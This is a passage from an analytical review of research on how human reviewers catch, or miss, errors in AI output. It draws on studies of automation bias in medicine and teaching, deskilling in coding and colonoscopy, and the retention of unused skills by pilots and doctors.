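More experienced reviewers are usually harder to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

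| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so an employer who watched them only on those cases would have had little idea which of them could catch an error. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right.

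These figures alone don't show why the less experienced radiologists did so badly. Correct suggestions may have raised their scores in the first column, so they might have rated many of the mammograms wrongly even without a suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. They were looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, and in some scans the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Without the AI, the inexperienced and very experienced readers each rated those scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 as a group. With the false marks, the inexperienced readers' total fell to 7, the moderately experienced readers' total fell from 18 to 14, and the very experienced readers' total stayed at 19.

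By this measure, the inexperienced readers could therefore judge these scans about as well as the experts, but they abandoned their judgment when the AI disagreed. Readers may need to know more to contradict an AI than to read a scan on their own. But the study had only nine readers in three groups, so each total probably comes from three people. The false marks also showed readers where to look. When an AI misses an aneurysm, there is no mark to question, so experts might be easier to mislead.

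*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with incorrect AI output more often. It describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants much less accurate than they were without advice. People also defer to the AI more when an answer is harder to check independently, a finding that may matter more for reviewers in general. A reviewer is therefore likely to trust the AI most on the claims that most need an expert.

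### Doctors who gave up a right answer

The clearest way to tell whether reviewers miss an AI error through ignorance or deference is to record their own answers before showing them the AI's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 doctors in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, the doctors saw an AI assistant's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

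The assistant was a considerable help overall. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right ones spoiled. For a reviewer, however, the important cases are those in which the assistant was wrong. The published counts imply that there were 92 of these:

| Doctor's first answer | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 31 | 17 |
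| Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The doctors ended up wrong in 61 of the 92 cases, about two thirds. In 44 of the 61, they had started without the right answer, and in the other 17 they had it and gave it up. Lack of knowledge therefore accounted for more of the failures than deference did, even among doctors working in their own specialty.

The split is approximate. Some of the right first answers were probably lucky guesses, and a doctor who gives up a guess isn't ignoring knowledge. On the other hand, committing to an answer first may have helped the doctors resist the assistant. If they had seen its answer straight away, as reviewers usually do, they might never have thought of the right one.

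The sources seem to have made a large difference. Doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the assistant's wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when they thought none did. The researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, so the cause is uncertain. Doctors whom the assistant had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. Still, checking that a source supports an answer doesn't establish that the answer is right, because the source may support a treatment in general when the patient in question needs a different one.

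In the 44 cases where both the doctor and the assistant were wrong, the assistant may sometimes have made matters worse by agreeing with the doctor. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, the pathologist became more attached to that estimate. The experimenters called this "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect. Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer protects them only against mistakes they don't share with it.

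Randomized experiments confirm that bad advice can cause errors. In one by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. *AI Consilium* also summarizes trials in which doctors with access to a language model did no better than the model alone. Those trials are less informative about error detection, because an average score combines cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong.

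Averages can also make the problem look negligible. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%. Only 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These figures are reassuring about the system as a whole, but they don't show how often reviewers caught the AI's errors, which depends on how many errors it made. Twelve harmful adoptions would be 1.2% of 1,000 errors but 60% of 20.

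### Errors that need no special knowledge

Another way to rule out ignorance is to tell people everything they need to know. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct, and an existing grade of five out of ten. Some teachers read that this grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave the grade they thought the work deserved.

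For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was eight and the suggested five was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was two and the suggested five was too lenient. Anyone who left the five unchanged would be three points out. The teachers' average distance from the fair grade was:

| Suggested grade | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI system |
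|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Goulas and colleagues emphasize the first row. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they found that the AI label increased the distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. The difference in the second row could easily be due to chance.

But the distances in all four cells are large compared with the effect of the label. Reviewers left about half of the harsh error and more than half of the lenient one uncorrected, whether the grade was attributed to an AI or a person. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a more general reluctance to move far from a suggested grade. Replacing an AI system with a human colleague would remove only a small part of the problem.

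Teachers may have had reasons for giving a different grade, so not all of the remaining distance is a failure to notice errors. In comments at the end, some stressed the importance of a student's illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. A teacher who raised a two to a four out of kindness would count as inaccurate. This could explain some of the results for lenient grades, but it can't explain why teachers left harsh grades too low.

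The label mattered most among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but nothing in them suggests that general education or familiarity with technology protects people from the label's influence. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade made the AI look more competent. This explanation is doubtful because the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader whether it was harsh or lenient, and they gave those ratings only after grading.

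The experiment shows that people can fail to correct an error even when they have all the facts, but it doesn't show whether they overlooked the list or read it and deferred to the grade. The only reward for completing the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity, so some teachers may have hurried. In real grading, teachers would also have to work out which answers were correct, and they would miss some additional errors because they didn't know.

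Warning people might help if they don't look for AI errors. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told about the AI's errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Participants reported this at the end, and people who expect errors may be readier to say they saw some, so the figures don't show that a warning makes anyone better at telling correct output from incorrect output.

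### How close the reviewer's own field must be

Many offices will not have a specialist available, so it would help to know whether someone from a neighbouring field would do. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment comparing employees from neighbouring and distant fields at IG Group, a British financial technology firm. Employees planned and then wrote an article for the company's website, some of them with a randomly assigned AI tool. The three groups were web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, marketing specialists who didn't usually write them, and data scientists and software developers whose work didn't involve writing (Fortune, 2026).

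Executives at the firm rated the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these averages:

| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, everyone could produce a good plan, and the marketing specialists wrote articles almost as good as the regular writers'. The technology specialists' articles were not as close, and scored about the same with AI (3.38) as without it (3.42). Many of these specialists pasted the AI's suggestions straight into their articles. After interviewing participants, the researchers concluded that the technology specialists lacked the knowledge to decide which suggestions to keep.

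This is a plausible account of poor reviewing, but the experiment measured the quality of the finished work, not error detection. The researchers didn't report planting errors in the AI's suggestions or counting how many each group caught. An article's style could earn it a high rating despite an invented statistic, or a low one despite complete accuracy. The experiment also had only 78 participants, about 13 for each combination of group and tool. The results suggest that colleagues from a neighbouring field can use AI text well, but don't show whether they would notice its mistakes.

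The medical evidence suggests that reviewers need quite specific knowledge to catch factual and diagnostic errors. Primary care physicians know far more about skin than the public does, yet they rarely identified a condition from a picture without help. The Brazilian residents who practised on diseases that cause jaundice were no better protected against a misleading cue about diarrhoea. But knowledge that closely matches the task doesn't guarantee success, since family doctors missed most of the errors in replies to the kind of patients they treat.

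How closely a reviewer's expertise must match the subject probably also depends on the error. The manager of a diesel bus fleet, who has never run an electric bus, would probably catch both the wrong fuel figure and the missing chargers in the bus briefing. But if the briefing included chargers and only underestimated the power they need, the manager might know no more about that than the official does, and the office would need an electrical engineer.

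## What AI assistance does to the skills of reviewers

People usually learn to review work in a field by doing that work themselves. If AI systems take over much of it, people get less practice, which could affect their skills in three ways:

- They may never acquire a skill, because the AI system does the tasks that would have taught it.
- They may lose a skill that they used to have.
- They may keep a skill but use it with less effort, because they expect the AI system to catch what they miss.

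Any of these can lower a test score. To tell them apart, researchers have to know what people could do before they used the AI system and how quickly they recover without it.

### Learning to code with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI assistance stops programmers from acquiring the skills they need to supervise AI-written code. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search.

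Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than about 77% of the other group. The AI group had finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

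The gap was widest on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz most like reviewing. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own. Some of these errors taught them about Trio. For example, a program gives a warning if the programmer starts an operation but forgets to wait for it, a concept the quiz tested. However, the researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall gap.

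The quiz left out recall of syntax, so the AI group's low score means they understood less about how the Trio library works. That understanding would help a reviewer notice when AI-written code misuses the library. But they took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio at work.

### Six ways of using the same assistant

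The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 of its members into six patterns:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
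| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69%, much the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more able or more curious to begin with. If so, they might have scored well above 69% without it, which would mean the assistant can do harm even when people ask it the right questions.

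The people who had the assistant check their code were the slowest and scored the lowest. They may have relied on it because they were struggling, but they also handed over the task that would have taught them to find errors. Typing out the AI's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it.

Programmers now often use AI agents, which write and run code with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, because they don't have to think about what to ask.

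### Answers and hints

A larger experiment with students also suggests that the type of help matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48%, but when those students took an exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI help.

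Other students used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers. Their practice scores rose by 127%, but they did only about as well on the exam as students without AI. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but a manager who judged trainees by the work they produced with AI could still badly overestimate what they had learned.

### Facts that people expect to look up

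People may also fail to learn facts because they expect a computer to keep them. In a 2011 study of what became known as the "Google effect", the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner asked people to type trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

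In 2018, a project led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, including one from Sparrow's paper, which failed to replicate. That experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, by measuring how quickly they named the colour of words such as "Google". It didn't test how well people remember saved facts, so the failure is a reason to be more cautious about the paper but doesn't refute its memory results.

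A 2024 meta-analysis by Chen Gong and Yang Yang found evidence for a Google effect overall, with a weaker effect among people who already knew more. Because it combined studies of quite different outcomes, its average is a poor guide to how much any one person forgets.

Even if the effect is real, it may not matter much for reviewers. The experiments tested memory for isolated facts, such as the size of an ostrich's eye, which a reviewer can usually look up. They didn't test whether people who rely on search engines fail to develop schemas or a sense of rough magnitudes, which would be a more serious loss.

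### Giving up sooner

AI assistance might also make people less willing to work at a problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. Participants worked through a series of fraction or reading problems, some with an assistant based on GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem they liked. On the last three, the results were:

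| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the experiment. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping also became small enough that it could be due to chance.

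In all three experiments, skipped problems accounted for about half of the gap in problems solved, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because adults don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. People without AI had just practised on more problems by themselves, which could explain why they made fewer mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have been getting instant answers also come to find unaided work slow and tiring.

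In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well at the start, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so some other difference between the groups may explain the gap.

A reviewer who gives up easily may stop checking a long report after a few pages. But participants in these experiments had little reason to persist, because they got the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it. An official who has to answer for mistakes has more reason to persist. The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might disappear within hours.

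### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence that AI assistance makes experienced people less skilled comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen.

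Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021, turning it on for some days and off for others. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 that the same doctors did without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

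The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time.

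The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and doctors find adenomas far more often in older people (35.6% of those aged 60 or over, compared with 14.8% of younger patients). More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall. But they adjusted only for whether a patient was 60 or over, so a 40-year-old and a 59-year-old counted as the same age. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also thinks some differences between the patients probably remain. Zhou adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their searching.

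The fall is harder to interpret because doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. Either the system didn't make up for a large loss of skill, or something else, such as a change in patients or workload, had lowered detection rates for everyone.

The fall was also uneven. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be chance. On these figures, the five women accounted for about two thirds of the overall fall. They started with unusually high rates, which tend to drop back towards the average even if nothing has changed. Budzyń and colleagues mention the same possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

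### A lost skill or less effort?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

People who get used to waiting for an AI system's marks may search less thoroughly when the system is unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that support this idea. In one, people's eyes moved around the screen less when an AI system was marking growths. In the other, doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

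The doctors may also have turned their attention to something else, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study. For example, doctors who trust the AI to spot growths might spend more time making sure that the camera sees the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. But the Polish study didn't measure what else the doctors did, so it provides no evidence that they became better at anything.

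In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more:

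| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. The less experienced ones improved while they had the AI, but afterwards they were no better or worse than at the start when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. The trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss of skill as large as the fall in Poland, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the results for that group are less certain.

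Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the effect of AI may wear off after people stop using it. That would fit reduced effort better than a lost skill, because people can change a habit more quickly than they can relearn how to recognize an adenoma. But the studies also used different AI systems and measures, and the fall in the Polish study may have had nothing to do with AI.

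Reduced effort would still be a problem because reviewers will usually have an AI system at hand, and someone who searches properly only after several months without AI is not much use for checking its work.

### When assistance teaches

AI may even improve people's unaided skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. The study covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor did without AI after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more of the flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

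The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and it didn't randomly assign them to train with or without AI. One or two unusually careful doctors could explain the whole difference. Still, it's plausible that the AI taught them something. Orzeszko and colleagues think its frequent alerts got trainees into the habit of examining the bowel thoroughly. The doctors who trained with AI later took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though withdrawal times were missing for many patients.

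This assistant also left more for the learner to do than the one in the coding experiment. It marked a spot on the screen, but the trainee still had to move the camera, look at the spot and decide whether it was a growth, while a supervisor corrected mistakes. The trainee therefore got a series of examples with feedback, much like in a perceptual learning module. An assistant that writes a whole program leaves the programmer nothing to practise unless they choose to study the result.

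People who are already good may also keep improving. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors. Those who had found many adenomas before AI was introduced continued to improve in colonoscopies they did without it, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so the improvement may have had other causes.

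In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East read the Japanese results less favourably. Doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients when working without AI but only 0.7% when working with it. Henry and East suggest that the AI leads doctors to overlook more important growths by drawing their attention to tiny, mostly harmless ones.

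*Reply to Henry and East* answers that there were only 47 cancers in total, averaging about 2 cm across, so doctors would be unlikely to miss them with or without AI. The researchers think the two groups of patients probably differed in some way the study didn't measure. Their explanation seems more likely, but a similar risk could exist in other kinds of review. A reviewer whose AI system flags every misplaced comma may have less attention left for a missing cost.

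### Unaided skill and catching AI errors

Most of these studies measured how well people worked alone after using AI. None planted errors in an AI system's output and tested whether people became worse at catching them. Even for unaided work, *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, that directly showed clinicians getting worse.

Unaided skill matters most when the AI misses something, such as an adenoma, because the doctor then has to find it alone. Suppose a doctor working alone finds 60 of every 100 adenomas, and an AI system marks 90. If the doctor finds all the marked ones and 60% of the other ten, the two together miss four. Now suppose the doctor's skill drops by a fifth, roughly the relative size of the fall in Poland. The doctor would miss 52 adenomas instead of 40 when working alone, but only about five instead of four when working with the AI.

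In this example, the loss therefore matters far more if the AI system breaks down than if it keeps working. But the calculation probably overstates how well the doctor would do, because adenomas that the AI misses may also be harder than average for people to see.

When the AI says something false, a reviewer's skill without AI is a weaker predictor of whether they will catch the error. For example, a test without AI would not have shown how often the inexperienced readers of brain scans deferred to the AI's false marks. Using AI could also make people better reviewers in one respect, by showing them which mistakes a system tends to make, even as they get worse at doing the work themselves.

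Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately measure doctors' performance with and without AI. Hospitals could then see whether unaided skill is falling and whether AI makes up for it. But if the AI is usually right, they would learn little from either measure about how often doctors catch its mistakes. To find that out, a hospital would also have to record what doctors do when the AI is wrong, or give them cases with seeded errors.

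## How fast unused knowledge fades and what keeps it

Many of today's reviewers learned their field before AI systems took over much of the work. How long that knowledge lasts without use depends on how well they learned it and what kind of knowledge it is. Nobody seems to have followed people who review AI output for long enough to measure this, but studies of school subjects, medicine and flying give some idea of how fast unused knowledge fades.

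### From school Spanish to medical science

For *Semantic memory content in permastore* (1984), Bahrick tested 733 people who had learned Spanish at school, some of them 50 years earlier. Most had hardly used the language since. Their knowledge declined for three to six years, then stayed about the same for up to 30 years before declining again. Bahrick called the knowledge that lasted the "permastore", and estimated that people lose an item either within six years or after more than 25.

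The final decline may be due to age, not disuse. Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991) raise this possibility about a similar study of names and faces. Memory in that study dropped sharply after 47 years, when the participants were in their late sixties.

People who had studied more Spanish and earned higher grades in it remembered more of it later. If the same is true of other subjects, a reviewer who learned a field thoroughly could remember much of it for decades, while one who relied on an AI system for most of the work of learning it would have less knowledge to retain.

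Doctors also forget slowly. *Very long-term retention of basic science knowledge in doctors after graduation* (2011) reports that Dutch medical students answered about 40% of basic science questions correctly, while doctors who had practised for many years answered 25% to 30% correctly. The doctors' scores include knowledge they still used. They lost little of their unused knowledge in the first 18 months to two years, but retained only 15% to 20% after 25 years or more.

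Other studies of schools and medical courses found that students forgot faster. After one year, they typically retained two thirds to three quarters of what they had learned, and after two years, slightly less than half. Albert and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on doctors and found that regular practice helps them retain basic science, though this varies by subject.

All these studies tested what people remembered, not whether they could spot an error. A doctor who has forgotten the steps of a chemical pathway may still notice an absurd dose.

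### Which skills fade faster

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who stopped practising after training. They measured the loss in standard deviations. The average was 0.95, so a typical person ended up about level with the 17th percentile of people who had just finished training. Some skills faded more than others:

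| Faded more | Loss | Faded less | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks | 1.15 | Physical tasks | 0.75 |
| Tasks judged by accuracy | 1.00 | Tasks judged by speed | 0.32 |
| Knowledge tested by recall | 0.96 | Knowledge tested by recognition | 0.85 |

Reviewing is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so it is among the skills that fade more. The small difference in the last row also gives little reason to expect that reviewers can recognize errors long after they can no longer recall the facts, although choosing the right answer in a test is different from noticing a wrong one in a report.

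The averages don't give a reliable rate of loss over time. The loss was 1.01 standard deviations after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months and 1.27 after more than a year, with only three results in the last group. Skills don't improve without use, so the smaller loss at one to three months is probably due to other differences between the studies. Most took place in laboratories, and *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) reports that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, mostly covering short intervals.

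Losses may be smaller at work, where research on training relevant to organizations found an average of about 0.38 standard deviations. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* also reports, as Arthur and colleagues did, that skills fade more for mentally demanding tasks. But it found greater losses for tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as a preflight check, while Arthur and colleagues found greater losses for open-ended tasks, such as problem solving. Either way, open-ended skills are the bigger worry for reviewers, because an office can write down a fixed sequence of checks.

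### Pilots who let the computer fly

Airline pilots resemble AI reviewers more closely than people who have stopped practising do, because pilots work regularly while automated systems do much of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience.

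The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, they went off course on only one of 48 course assignments while approaching the airport area. Only two said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did much worse without the computer that tracks the route. They could still operate the older navigation equipment, but some lost track of where they were or what they had to do next. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

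The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. The number of pilots who did each of the following was:

| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | Faulty airspeed readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

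Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many didn't check other instruments or work out the cause in time to avoid trouble. An experienced reviewer who has let an AI system do the work for years may similarly sense that a forecast is wrong but struggle to find the faulty assumption.

Reviewers may notice errors less reliably than pilots do, though, because a false sentence in an AI-written report can look just like the true ones around it. A strange instrument reading stands out during a flight, and pilots in a simulator probably expect something to go wrong.

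The study also didn't test the pilots before they began using automation. They remembered getting plenty of navigation training, but some may never have been very good at it. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their skills by actively following what the computer does. If so, a reviewer could benefit from working through an AI system's reasoning instead of just reading its conclusion. But people who are easily distracted may navigate worse whatever their habits with automation.

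### The ironies of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in a paper called "Ironies of automation". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An organization automates routine work and keeps a person to take over when the automation fails.
2. That person's skill came from doing the routine work, and needs practice to survive.
3. The automation now does that work, so the person gets less practice.
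4. Failures tend to happen in unusual situations, which demand more skill than routine ones.
5. The organization therefore relies on someone who is out of practice to handle the hardest cases.

Bainbridge's argument applies much better to diagnosing a flaw in an unfamiliar forecast than to catching an AI's mistakes in routine work. A reviewer needs little practice to notice, for example, that a briefing gives two different sizes for the same bus fleet.

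The second step is also too strong if it means that all unused skill disappears, since people kept some of their Spanish for decades. But the argument depends on the person having once been skilled, and new reviewers may never reach that point, as the coding experiment with Trio suggests.

### Human skill as a reserve

Gan and Gan (2026) model this concern mathematically in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In their model, an organization's reviewers work with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable, and the organization has to decide how much to spend on keeping the reviewers skilled.

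The model builds on sensitivity (d'), the measure of how well someone tells wrong items from right ones. If the reviewers and the checker provide independent evidence, their contributions to the square of d' add up:

d'² = *B* + *K* + *G*

- *B* is what people could detect without training for the task.
- *K* is what the reviewers' expertise adds.
- *G* is what the checker adds, which in the example falls to zero when the checker is unavailable.

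Expertise fades unless the organization renews it:

*K* in the next period = *qK* + *u*

Here *q* is the share of expertise that survives from one period to the next, and *u* is the expertise that people gain from practice and training. The organization chooses *u* to minimize the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. The model assumes that the organization foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from errors. It also assumes that everyone knows when the checker is unavailable, and that errors are no more common then.

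A better checker usually makes extra human skill less valuable while the checker is working. Suppose that untrained people have a *B* of 0.25 and that reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct items. The model then implies that raising *K* from 0 to 1 would have these effects:

| | Errors caught when *K* = 0 | Errors caught when *K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 13% | 30% |
| Weak checker (*G* = 2.25) | 47% | 59% |
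| Strong checker (*G* = 16) | 99.1% | 99.4% |

The same training that catches another 17 errors in 100 without a checker catches less than one more with the strong checker.

Gan and Gan prove that a better checker always makes skill less valuable if the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. At lower rates, this still holds if the checker and untrained people together would catch at least half of the errors. Otherwise, a better checker can make skill more valuable, because reviewers who must be nearly certain before objecting may need evidence from both the checker and their own expertise.

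In their main example, Gan and Gan compare three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each loses 15% of its expertise per period unless it renews it. After a long time with a working checker, the checker becomes unavailable:

| Checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
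| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strong checker had stopped routine practice, so its reviewers were little better than untrained people when the checker failed. They recovered most of their skill through practice and training, but not in time for their first decisions after the failure.

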